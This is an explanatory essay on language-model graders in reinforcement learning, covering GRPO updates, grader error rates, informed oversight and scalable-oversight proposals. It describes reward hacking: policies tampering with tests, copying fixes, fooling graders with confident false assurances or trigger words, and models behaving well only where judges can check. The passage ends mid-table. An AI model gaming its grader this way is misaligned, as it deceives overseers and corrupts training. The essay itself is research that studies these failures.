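# Using the Strongest Available Model as the Grader in Reinforcement Learning: Cost, Self-Grading and Human Audit

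## How one model grades another during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning comes late in a language model's training, after the model has learned from a very large amount of text and can produce fluent answers. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. A short program can score arithmetic, but no such program exists for much of what people want from a language model, such as a medical explanation or a research summary, so developers now often use another language model to score these tasks.

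The *policy* is the model being trained. A *rollout* is one complete answer or sequence of actions that the policy produces during training. The *grader* is the model or program that scores each rollout, and its score is used as the reward.

### The training loop

One round starts with a prompt from a stored collection. The policy answers it several times, with some randomness so that the answers differ, and the grader scores each answer. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, reduces the update that follows to the product of the direction in parameter space that makes a given answer more likely and a number for how good that answer was. A positive number makes the answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. The grader influences the policy only through this number, so it can favor some of the policy's answers over others but cannot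 show it a better one.

The number is the *advantage*, and it measures how an answer compares with the average. An older algorithm, PPO, needed a separate network to estimate the average, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which takes the average from the rollouts themselves:

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

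Every token (a word or part of a word) in a rollout receives the same advantage, regardless of which sentence earned the grade.

Groups can be large. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 rollouts for each of about 144,000 questions, so one pass over the questions takes about 9.2 million grades. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a reasoning model, describes groups of 128. The trainer first draws 16 rollouts and drops the prompt if fewer than 5% or more than 80% of them earn a reward. It then applies a similar filter to the full group, with limits of 10% and 80%.

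The filters remove groups whose rollouts all got the same grade, because those groups contribute nothing to training. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong grades the size of the GRPO update is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's grades, √(k(G − k))/G, where G is the number of rollouts and k is the number graded 1. The update is therefore zero when all the rollouts pass or all fail, and largest when half pass. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, they put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight.

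### One wrong grade

Suppose the policy attempts a physics problem eight times and gets it right twice. A grader that makes no mistakes gives two 1s and six 0s. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

Suppose one of the bad rollouts ends with a wrong number and a paragraph confidently claiming to have double-checked it, and the grader mistakenly gives it a 1. The mean rises to 0.375 and the standard deviation to 0.484.

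| Rollouts | Correct grade | Advantage | Grade after the slip | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two good ones | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.29 |
| The misgraded bad one | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.29 |
| Five other bad ones | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.77 |

The policy now moves toward the misgraded answer as strongly as toward each good one, so a third of the total upward push goes to a wrong answer. The multiplier on the update in Bay and Yearick's formula even grows slightly, from 0.433 to 0.484, so its size doesn't reveal the mistake. Some developers leave out the division by the standard deviation, which changes the amounts but not the signs. In that case, the misgrade moves the bad rollout's advantage from −0.25 to +0.625.

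The wrong number won't help the policy on the next prompt, but the paragraph of false assurance might. Its tokens carry the same advantage as the rest of the rollout, so if such paragraphs regularly get past the grader, the policy will produce more of them.

A grading error does more damage on a harder problem. If all eight attempts fail and the grader marks them all as failures, there is no update. If it wrongly passes one, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, so the whole update comes from the error. Large groups with a filter give some protection. Microsoft AI's filter discards groups with a pass rate below 10%, which would remove a group of 128 rollouts where the only pass was a mistake. A trick that fools the grader in one rollout out of eight would still get through, because its pass rate is 12.5%.

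### Kinds of grader

The cheapest grader is a rule or a test. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which the policy puts its final answer to a math problem in a box for a program to check, and a compiler runs its code against test cases. DeepSeek used rules wherever it could because it considered them resistant to manipulation, but they are only partly so. When Microsoft AI's staff reviewed coding rollouts that a monitoring model had flagged, they found the policy looking up the original fix on the internet, retrieving it from the repository's version history, and tampering with the tests. Rules also reject some correct answers, which *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) gives as one reason for the move to model graders. The other reason it gives is that rules work only where a program can verify the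 result.

A *reward model* is a language model that developers fine-tune to predict human judgments. Microsoft AI's version reads several candidate answers side by side and predicts the score from 1 to 5 that annotators would give each. Its scores are noisier for candidates later in the list, so the trainer runs it once per candidate, rotating the list so that each comes first. The reward is the probability the model assigns to a score of 5. To change what such a model rewards, developers must collect new human data and retrain it.

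A developer can change how a *prompted* language model grades by rewriting its instructions. In the simplest form, the model reads the prompt and the rollout and returns a mark from 1 to 10. It may also be given a known correct answer. Grading without one is called *reference-free grading*. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained policies both ways and tested them on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. The policy trained on reference-free marks scored 23.9%, while the one trained on marks given with a reference answer scored 31.7%. This makes sense, since a grader can often see that two answers agree without being able to produce either.

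A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and a rubric grader marks the rollout against each of them. In Gunjal and colleagues' version every criterion is a yes-or-no question, and

score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria per prompt and labeled each as essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9). A rubric splits one large judgment into several smaller ones, and the grader can get any of them wrong. With one criterion of each type, a rollout that meets only the essential criterion and avoids the pitfall scores 1.9 out of 2.9, or 0.66. If the grader also wrongly credits the important criterion, the score rises to 0.90.

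Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single overall mark, which worked better than adding up fixed weights. On the same 1,000 HealthBench prompts, this method reached 35.9% when the rubric's writer had seen a reference answer and 32.0% when it had not. Human-written rubrics gave 34.8%. The reference answer therefore helps even when it is used only to write the rubric. In the paper's main comparisons, however, one small model, GPT-4o-mini, both supplied the training rewards and judged the finished policies, so part of any gain could come from fitting that model's grading patterns.

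Developers combine these graders. Microsoft AI, for example, runs some before others and gives an unsafe answer the minimum reward without grading its quality.

### Errors and reward hacking

A yes-or-no grader has a *false-positive rate*, the share of bad rollouts it accepts, and a *false-negative rate*, the share of good rollouts it rejects. The misgraded physics answer was a false positive. Subtracting both rates from one gives J, a single measure of how informative the grades are.

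Measuring either rate requires a second set of judgments for comparison. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of three frontier models from different developers as a *reference grader*, a stronger grader that only checks the training grader and never supplies the reward. They compared five candidate graders with the panel's majority vote on each criterion. On medical prompts, GPT-5 gave credit that the panel refused in 4.4% of judgments and withheld credit that the panel gave in 3.0%. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 10.3% and 6.8%. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model, was far more lenient, at 37.1% and 1.0%. These are shares of all judgments, so each grader's false-positive rate in the strict sense, counted only over unmet criteria, is higher. The panel also consists of language models, and Mahmoud and colleagues treat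 it as a stronger reference, not as the truth.

The rates don't measure whether the policy can exploit the errors. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a model grader's score into true quality, a bias term and random noise. Noise slows learning, but it favors no particular kind of answer and tends to cancel over many rollouts. Bias is consistent, so if a grader overrates long answers, flattery, or answers that include claims of their own correctness, every round of training pushes the policy toward them. An *exploitable error* is a mistake that the policy can learn to trigger, and *reward hacking* is raising the grader's score without raising the quality it is meant to measure. Microsoft AI had a mild case in which its rubric judges tended to push answers toward greater length, and it had to add a penalty for answers outside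 an acceptable length range.

A better grader prevents only some undeserved rewards. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish grader failures, in which the grader credits a criterion that the answer does not meet, from gaps in the rubric. If the rubric lists ten facts to include but has no criterion against false statements, even a flawless grader will reward an answer that contains all ten facts and several errors.

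### From human comparisons to rubrics

OpenAI set the pattern in 2022 with InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors, collected rankings of model answers to about 33,000 prompts, and trained a reward model to predict those rankings. The reward model then graded answers to another 31,000 prompts, and its scores served as the reward. Evaluators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. Later that year, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a language model in place of most of the human rankers. They wrote around ten principles, had the model choose the better of two answers according to a principle, and trained the reward model on those choices, keeping human labels only for helpfulness.

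A rubric applies the principles to a single prompt. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe a constitution as a prior distribution over criteria and a rubric as a sample from it, conditioned on a particular prompt. Gunjal and colleagues used such rubrics as rewards in 2025, and by mid-2026 large developers had included rubrics in their main training recipes. Microsoft AI uses rubric-guided judges alongside a reward model trained on human preferences. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes dropping conventional reward models and having the policy itself grade hard-to-verify tasks using rubrics. Reinforcement learning then improves both the policy's grading and its answers. OpenAI's alignment blog describes training a model to write rubrics that agree with a reward model's labels.

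Open-ended tasks drove this change. When a task has an answer key or a test suite, a program can do the grading, and the grader's capability is not a concern. But judging whether a medical answer covers the right risks, or whether a summary misrepresents its source, takes a reader who understands the subject, and no team of experts can read millions of rollouts. Facebook Research's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model* therefore replaces both the fixed checker and the single-number reward model with a language model that reasons before it grades. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this flexibility comes with a strong dependency on the quality of the grader.

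That paper's title gives one answer to how strong the grader has to be. Bai and colleagues had set a more demanding condition in 2022, that the supervisor's capability grow in proportion to that of the model it supervises. If they are right, someone has to pay for a strong model to read every rollout, and it matters how much of that expense a developer can avoid. A developer whose policy is already the strongest model available has no stronger grader to use, so the grader must be the policy itself, an earlier model, or something weaker. In all of these cases, somebody also has to check the grader more than once. *DeepSeekMath* warned in 2024 that a reward model may stop being good enough as the policy it grades improves, and the training scores alone will not show when that has happened.

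## The argument that a grader should be at least as capable as the policy

Bai and colleagues' condition that a supervisor should grow more capable along with the model it supervises rests on an argument older than language-model graders. Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, developed this four-step argument in essays from the mid-2010s about training one agent on another's judgments.

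1. Training makes the policy produce more of whatever the grader scores highly, whether or not it is good.
2. If the policy knows something about the quality of its answers that the grader does not, some bad answers may get good scores, and the policy has the information to pick them out.
3. Training reinforces those answers, because they score better than honest ones.
4. So the grader should know at least as much as the policy about whether each answer is good.

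Here, a policy "knows" something if the information affects its answers. The argument doesn't assume that the policy plans to cheat. Two of Christiano's terms are still used. *Adequate oversight* is oversight good enough to train on, and *informed oversight* is the problem of getting the overseer the information it needs.

Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a 2016 entry in an online reference work, gives a more precise version. Let U(y) be the true worth of an answer y and B(y) the grader's score. Training pushes the policy toward the answer with the highest expected score. That is also the best answer if B is an *efficient estimate* of U relative to the policy, meaning roughly that nothing the policy knows helps to predict the grader's error:

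expected value of B(y) − U(y), given what the policy knows = 0, for every y

The grader can make many mistakes under this condition, as long as the policy cannot predict them. Suppose the policy can write an honest essay worth 0.7, which the grader scores correctly, or copy one worth 0.2. The grader gives the copy 0 if it notices the copying and 0.9 if it doesn't. If it notices with probability p, copying earns 0.9(1 − p) on average, which is more than 0.7 whenever p is below about 22%. Training therefore favors copying if the grader catches one copy in five, but honest writing if it catches one in four.

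Step 2 of the argument has a gap, because training can also exploit grader errors that the policy has no information about. If a phrase happens to trigger a flaw in the grader, the update reinforces it, even though nothing in the policy marks it as a trick. The paragraph of false assurance in the physics example could spread this way. So a grader that knows everything the policy knows is protected against exploits that depend on the policy knowing more than the grader, but training can still find others by blind search.

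### Why a smarter grader is not enough

Step 4 requires more of a grader than intelligence. Christiano and Arbital both argue that a grader can be much more intelligent than the policy and still fail, because producing an answer generates evidence about the answer that the finished text does not contain.

Christiano's example is plagiarism, where the policy is supposed to produce something original but instead alters an existing work. The policy needs only one source to copy, but a judge has to compare the work with every source to establish that it is original. Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, sets the example in a library. The policy writes a critical analysis using the library's books, and the judge has time to read only a small fraction of them. If there are a million books and the judge reads a hundred at random for each essay, it has a 1 in 10,000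 chance of finding the copied book. A smarter judge might notice a change of style or recognize a famous passage, but intelligence helps only through such clues in the text, and training rewards the policy for leaving fewer of them.

Saunders proposes compensating for rare detection with heavy penalties, citing Jeremy Bentham's 1789 rule that a penalty must grow as its certainty falls. If copying earns 0.9 when it succeeds and the judge catches it once in 10,000 attempts, a penalty of about 9,000 makes the average reward for copying negative.

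This works in theory, but it fits GRPO badly. If half the rollouts in each group of 64 are copies, the judge catches a copy in about 0.3% of groups, and in all the others the copies outscore the honest essays. When the judge does catch one, dividing by the standard deviation cancels most of the penalty, because no rollout in a group of 64 can have an advantage below −√63, or −7.94, however low its score. Saunders also notes that a policy that might plagiarize by accident would avoid Shakespeare, on whom so much already exists, and write about an obscure blog post instead, and that it would favor whatever violations are hardest to detect.

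Arbital's examples from cryptography describe a grading problem that hardly depends on the grader's intelligence. A one-way function such as SHA-256 turns any string into a code that is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. Suppose a good answer is a code made from a string that starts with 111. The policy can choose such a string and compute its code, but a grader who sees only the code cannot tell where it came from. Rewarding the policy for also supplying the string easily fixes this. But suppose a good answer is a code that does *not* come from any short string starting with 111. There is then no brief proof that an answer is good, and a policy that has a brief proof that its answer is bad gains nothing by supplying it. Plagiarism is similar, because a single book can prove copying but nothing short can prove originality. A comment on the entry restates the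 problem as how to elicit the arguments against an answer.

One response is to show the grader how the policy arrived at its answer. This can be simple if the policy searched the web, because a log lists the pages it opened. But if the policy memorized a passage in earlier training, there is no log, and the grader would have to understand something about how the policy works internally. Christiano also considered rewarding explanations by adding a score for informativeness to the score for quality. Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that the two scores conflict. The policy may get a higher total score by withholding an honest explanation that would lower its quality score, or by choosing answers that are easy to explain over answers that are good.

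Saunders's fix is to score each answer before reading its explanation, reward only explanations that contain something new, and apply what the grader has learned to later answers, so that a trick earns a reward only once. This works only if the explanations generalize to a whole class of tricks, and Saunders concedes that a policy may be able to perform a trick for some time before it can explain it.

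*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an extreme case in which an AI system's plan includes tampering with the cameras that people use to judge the result. The model that predicted the footage has the information that it is false, but the people judging it see only footage that looks fine.

### Skill, information and independence

A "stronger" grader could be stronger in several ways, and the argument does not support all of them equally.

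*Skill* is the ability to follow an answer's reasoning and find any mistakes in it. Larger and newer models mostly offer more of this skill.

*Information* can be about the task or about the answer. A reference solution or a source document gives the grader information about the task. A search log, or a record of what the policy tried and dropped, gives it information about the answer. The usual aids, such as answer keys, are all about the task, and even a perfect model essay on *Hamlet* would not help a judge see that the policy had copied a different essay. Christiano's examples depend on information about the answer.

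A grader is *independent* if its verdict is based on something other than the answer being judged. It loses independence when it accepts an answer's claims about itself without checking them, so some experimenters make the grader commit to its own solution before it reads the policy's. It also loses independence when it shares the policy's misconceptions.

A copy of the policy comes close to satisfying step 4, because it has the same skill and nearly the same knowledge. If both models share a false belief, the policy cannot predict the resulting error, and Arbital's condition holds. But the condition guarantees only that the policy gives the answers it judges best. A shared mistake still receives full reward and so persists, and blind search can still find answers that both models rate highly for bad reasons. A grader can therefore know as much as the policy and still be unable to correct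 it.

Adding more graders may not restore independence either. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that shared weights, data and training processes may make the outputs of AI systems more correlated than those of comparable humans. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) show in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* that if a rubric has M equally weighted criteria and the grader's errors on them are independent, the error variance of the total score is 1/M of that for one criterion. With ten criteria, that is 10%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, it is 55%, and a bias common to all ten does not shrink. The same arithmetic applies to a panel of ten graders.

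### The case that checking is easier than producing

The main objection to this argument is that judges routinely assess work they could not do themselves. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly base their research program on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. If so, a grader can be less skilled than the policy and still reward the right answers. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) supports the assumption with everyday examples. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and customers can choose a smartphone without knowing how to build one.

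Leike and colleagues note an exception for tasks with few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions. A bare "yes" contains nothing to check, so the grader has to work out the answer itself. They argue that requiring an explanation restores the grader's advantage, because explanations are usually easier to evaluate than to produce. But an explanation also gives the policy more text with which to persuade the grader, and a program can't check a medical rationale line by line as it can a formal proof.

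People often support the general claim that checking is easier than solving with the conjecture P ≠ NP. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and the conjecture is that some of them are slow to solve. The conjecture therefore applies only to problems that are easy to check in the first place. Outside that class, checking can be harder than solving. It is easy to write a program that halts, but no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

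A grader can reasonably give no credit for anything it cannot verify. A policy trained this way would learn to write programs that obviously halt. But the false-negative rate would rise, mostly because the grader would reject good answers it can't follow. If the policy is much more capable than its grader, those may be its best answers, and training would suppress them. The rule also doesn't catch an answer that looks verifiable but contains a well-hidden flaw.

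How much easier checking is depends on the task. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, lists examples across the range:

- A Sudoku takes a long time to solve and a moment to check.
- Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them.
- Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it.
- Proposing a new diet takes seconds, and finding out whether it benefits people in general takes years.

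Wei observes that developers can make a task easier to grade by preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests in advance. Whoever writes these needs to be skilled at the task, but the grader then needs very little skill.

Bhattarai and colleagues apply this to questions that have no single right answer. They started from roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents and had a large model, GPT-OSS-120B, write questions, each with a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. During training, the policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, was given only the question. GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same family as the rubric writer, graded the answers using the rubric and the source passage. Each training step required 2,048 grades (64 questions with 32 rollouts each), so it made sense to use the larger model once per question and the smaller one for every rollout. The trained policy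 earned 71.7% of the available reward on held-out questions and improved on four outside benchmarks of mathematical and scientific reasoning.

That is good evidence that the arrangement works, but weaker evidence that information can replace skill, because the grader was nominally larger than the policy and was not compared with a grader denied the passage. The comparisons were with earlier versions of the policy. Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench comparison of grading with and without a reference answer isolates the effect of information better. A grader can use a source passage to catch a claim that contradicts it, but if the policy adds a plausible claim that the passage doesn't cover, the grader has to rely on its own knowledge.

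Tools and extra time also help, within a budget. The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* points out that overseers have to decide how much effort to spend on each action, and that this determines how subtle a flaw they can catch. In reinforcement learning, even a little time per grade adds up. At a minute of expert time per grade, one pass over DeepSeekMath's questions would take about 153,000 hours, or roughly 77 working years.

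The objection to this argument is strongest for formal proofs and for code with thorough tests, where a weak checker can be very hard to fool. It is weaker for essays. If an essay makes 40 factual claims and one is false, a grader that looks up four of them at random has a one-in-ten chance of finding the false one.

Long research tasks are the most disputed case. Leike claimed in 2023 that academic research, including AI alignment research, is easier to evaluate than to produce. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives reasons to doubt this: AI agents are likely to make errors unlike human ones, and their solutions may involve arguments that humans cannot evaluate. Reviewers have learned where people usually go wrong, but that experience may not help them much in catching unfamiliar kinds of errors.

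Christiano, who formulated the problem of informed oversight, is himself optimistic about checking. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* traces nearly all of its disagreement with him to this optimism, because if checking is generally easy, delegating work to AI is generally viable. Part of the dispute seems to be about what counts as checking. Finding a security hole in a large program is hard because an attacker needs only one, so the reviewer has to look everywhere. Confirming a hole that someone else has pointed out is usually much easier. Optimists have this second kind of checking in mind, but it helps only if something reliably points out the holes.

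### Building a grader that stays ahead

A grader can't use an answer key when nobody knows the answer. Two proposals address this by using AI systems to strengthen the grader, so that it stays more capable than each new policy.

*Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2019) describes how to build a strong system out of many calls to a weak one. Suppose a model cannot answer whether salt or sugar is more soluble in water. A person, or another copy of the model, can ask it how people measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a liter (360 grams), then how much sugar (2 kilograms), and conclude that sugar is about six times more soluble. In Christiano's illustration, each call takes one second and the whole system is allowed a day, so it can make 86,400 calls in sequence and many more in parallel.

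People first use their own unaided judgments to train a model. Many copies of that model, working with people, then grade the training of a second, somewhat better model, copies of the second help grade a third, and so on. Each group of copies and people is an amplified version of the model, and no new policy should be better than the amplified version that grades it. Christiano's ALBA, an earlier and more complete training scheme, has the same structure, with a human as the first overseer.

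Amplification assumes that hard judgments break down into pieces that the weaker model can handle. Christiano tests this with a deliberately difficult case in which people who have never encountered calculus must write a good textbook on general relativity, each working for only one day. It may be impossible for any of them to understand the theory in that time, so the understanding would have to be spread across many people, who would still need to write correct sentences. Christiano calls this sort of barrier an *obstruction*, a threshold that no amount of amplification from below can cross, and leaves open whether important ones exist.

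The argument also assumes informed oversight. Training can teach the new policy patterns in the data that no series of questions to the old model would bring out, so the amplified grader may be more capable overall and still lack the facts it needs to judge a particular answer. Critics of ALBA add that a model may not keep behaving well as it becomes more capable, because a reward that works in ordinary circumstances can fail once the model can create extraordinary ones. In 2019, Christiano thought that existing solutions might already be good enough, or that capability amplification might turn out to be the original alignment problem restated.

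*Recursive reward modeling*, proposed by Leike and colleagues, keeps a human judge and adds AI assistants. In a talk, Leike describes it in levels. At level one, people can evaluate answers reliably on their own, and developers train assistants on those tasks. At level two, people need a level-one assistant to evaluate answers reliably. For instance, a model might write an entire code base while an assistant looks for bugs and a person confirms each one. Models trained at level two then assist people at level three.

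This assumes that evaluating a task always breaks down into easier tasks without going in circles, which may not be true. Demonstrating a bug may take a complicated test, and somebody then has to check the test, perhaps with another assistant. Leike raises the more serious difficulty of knowing when to trust the assistant, since it is designed to do work that people can't evaluate directly. A model may also be better than its trainers at recognizing which level a task belongs to, and so learn to behave well only on tasks that its current judges can evaluate.

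The evidence Leike had in 2023 covered only the lowest level. In an experiment on summaries, people found more flaws when they could read critiques written by a model, including flaws that other people had planted. Leike described the effect as still rather subtle. The result supports the claim that pointing out flaws helps a judge, but it doesn't show whether the benefit remains when the judge must also rely on the critic for things no person can confirm.

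### What only experiment can decide

The argument does establish that buying a more intelligent grader does not, by itself, supply missing information or independence.

Its conclusion, however, is about the best possible policy for a given grader, and no training run reaches that policy. Real runs start from a model that already writes fairly sensible answers, last for a limited number of training steps, and often include a penalty for moving too far from the starting point. An exploitable error in the grader does no harm if the policy never tries it. The argument's four steps cannot establish how soon a policy finds such errors, or whether it finds fewer of them when the grader is a larger model. They also cannot establish how much information makes up for a given lack of skill, which a developer needs to know to choose between a strong grader and a weak one with an answer key.

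The argument is also compatible with a policy outperforming its grader. Steps 1 to 3 describe how errors get into the policy, but a model may generalize from imperfect grades to the quality they were meant to reflect, which researchers study as weak-to-strong generalization. Whether it does depends on the pattern of the errors. If a weak grader's mistakes are scattered, answering correctly may well be the simplest way to earn high scores, but if they all favor confident prose, the simplest way may be to write confidently.

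## How grading errors change what the policy learns

A policy can learn from a grader that makes mistakes, but how well it learns depends on their pattern. In the simplest pattern, the mistakes are random, and the grader passes each bad rollout with one fixed probability and fails each good one with another.

### How J scales the learning signal

Let r be 1 for a good rollout and 0 for a bad one. Bad rollouts pass at the false-positive rate and good ones at one minus the false-negative rate, so one formula covers both cases:

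average grade = false-positive rate + J × r

J is therefore the gap between the average grade of a good rollout and that of a bad one. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each grade. The false-positive rate is part of every rollout's average grade, so it cancels:

average grade − average group mean = J × (r − share of good rollouts in the group)

With a perfect grader, J is 1 and only the bracket remains. Random errors multiply it by J.

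Suppose a grader has a false-positive rate of 0.3 and a false-negative rate of 0.1, so J is 0.6. In the earlier physics example, the policy gets two of eight attempts right. The average group mean is 0.45 with this grader, compared with 0.25 with a perfect one.

| Rollout | Average grade | Minus the group mean | With a perfect grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | +0.45 | +0.75 |
| Bad | 0.3 | −0.15 | −0.25 |

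Both differences shrink to 60% of their proper size. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks them further, to about 52%, because the wrong passes also spread out the grades.

These are averages, and individual groups can differ widely from them. This grader marks all eight rollouts correctly in only about one group in ten (0.9² × 0.7⁶), so most updates contain a grading error, and these errors average out only over many groups.

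### Slower learning, no learning and reversal

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extend this calculation to a whole training run. If p is the share of rollouts that are bad, they show that in the simplest case

rate of change of p = −(learning rate) × (J ÷ σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the grades. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides whether the policy improves. If J is above zero, bad rollouts die out, and a smaller J only slows this down. At J = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps. If J is zero, a bad rollout is as likely to pass as a good one, and the policy drifts without improving. If J is below zero, bad rollouts pass more often than good ones, and training makes the policy worse.

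To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs, and randomly flipped a test suite's verdicts at chosen rates. They did five runs of 1,410 steps for each setting. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of held-out problems on the first attempt.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
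| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The policy improved, stalled and got worse where the formula predicts. The drop at J = −0.1 is steeper than expected for a J so close to zero. Rad and colleagues think failing policies may also write longer answers, which hit the length limit and score zero, adding more false negatives.

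The two runs at J = 0.3 ended at different accuracies. With only false negatives, the policy gets few rewards, but all of them go to good rollouts. About 83% of the rollouts that pass at the start are bad when the grader makes only false positives, because the policy starts with few good ones. The equations predict that false negatives become the more harmful error late in training, when few bad rollouts are left, but a policy at 16% accuracy is far from that stage.

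All the runs stopped after two passes through the problems, so the experiment doesn't establish that noisy runs eventually catch up with clean ones. With a fixed budget, slower learning may simply leave the developer with a worse model. Grading errors also do permanent harm if the developer penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles where the penalty balances the push from the grades. A smaller J weakens that push, so training settles at a lower accuracy.

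### When errors hit a whole group at once

Real errors often come in clusters. If an answer key is wrong, for example, every rollout for that question gets the wrong grade. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) simulated this by reversing the grades of all rollouts for randomly chosen questions. Qwen-2.5-7B started at about 5% on MATH-500, a standard set of math problems. It peaked at 75.85% with correct grades and at 72.02% with grades reversed on 40% of questions, where J is only 0.2. Training failed when grades were reversed on 50% of questions, where J is zero.

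In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) explain why a policy can still learn from a grader that makes errors. Reversing all the grades in a group exactly reverses its advantages, so if this happens with probability q, the average advantage is (1 − 2q) times the correct one, and 1 − 2q is J. The multiplier is also J when the two error rates differ. Suppose the grader with rates of 0.3 and 0.1 makes each kind of error independently, and on a whole group at once. Then 63% of groups are graded correctly, 3% have their grades reversed, and the other 34% get identical grades, from which the policy learns nothing. The average advantage is therefore 0.63 − 0.03 = 0.60 times the correct one, which is again J.

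Their experiments trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems. Reversing the grades in 20% of groups lowered the score by less than one percentage point, and reversing them in 30% lowered it by about two, although with only 90 validation problems the true losses could be larger. Errors scattered across individual rollouts did more damage. The final score was 86.3% when they reversed 10% of rollout grades individually, compared with 88.3% when they reversed 10% of whole groups and 88.4% with correct grades, though the 86.3% figure comes from only two runs. Lv and colleagues had assumed that scattered errors barely matter. One likely reason they do matter is that with groups of eight, a 10% error rate per rollout puts at least one wrong grade in 57% of groups.

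J does not account for every result with random errors. When Lv and colleagues repeated their experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, reversing the grades on 30% of questions reduced the model's MATH-500 accuracy to zero. J is 0.4 in that case, so the formula predicts that the model will still learn, but more slowly.

Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to what the two models had learned before reinforcement learning. When they ignored correctness and rewarded Qwen for using any of 40 phrases such as "we know that", it still reached 70.21%. Much of its improvement must therefore have come from abilities it already had. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a similar difference. Qwen models improved on new problems even when almost all the training answers were wrong, while Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems.

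Qwen may improve despite bad grades partly because it is already familiar with the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), an October synthesis of 58 studies of grading errors, describes an experiment in which the related model Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, that model can reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers still disagree about how much of the gain this familiarity explains.

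### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

The policy that Lv and colleagues rewarded for phrases did not stay at 70%. Its responses grew longer as it repeatedly went back over its reasoning, until many hit the length limit before giving a final answer. The reward depended on a feature that the policy could produce at will. The derivation of J does not cover this case because it assumes that all bad rollouts have the same chance of passing.

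Suppose a grader is perfect except that it passes any rollout containing the word "python". The policy writes Python-style answers 10% of the time, and they are always wrong. The rest of the time it works through the problem and is right in 22% of cases. Its overall accuracy is about 20%, so about 80 of every 100 rollouts are wrong, and the grader passes 10 of those. The false-positive rate is 12.5% and J is 0.875, so the formula predicts learning at nearly full speed. But a Python-style rollout always earns 1, while a rollout that works through the problem earns 0.22 on average. Training favors the Python-style answers, and accuracy falls toward zero.

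J can't become negative in this example because the grader rejects no good rollouts, which makes J equal to one minus the false-positive rate. J declines as Python-style answers spread, but even at zero the formula predicts only that the policy stops improving, not that it gets worse.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment with real models in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, an open model from a different family, for 500 steps on adding and subtracting lists of decimal numbers. A program could check every answer exactly, and the researchers then introduced specific errors into the grading. The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems.

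| Error added to the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
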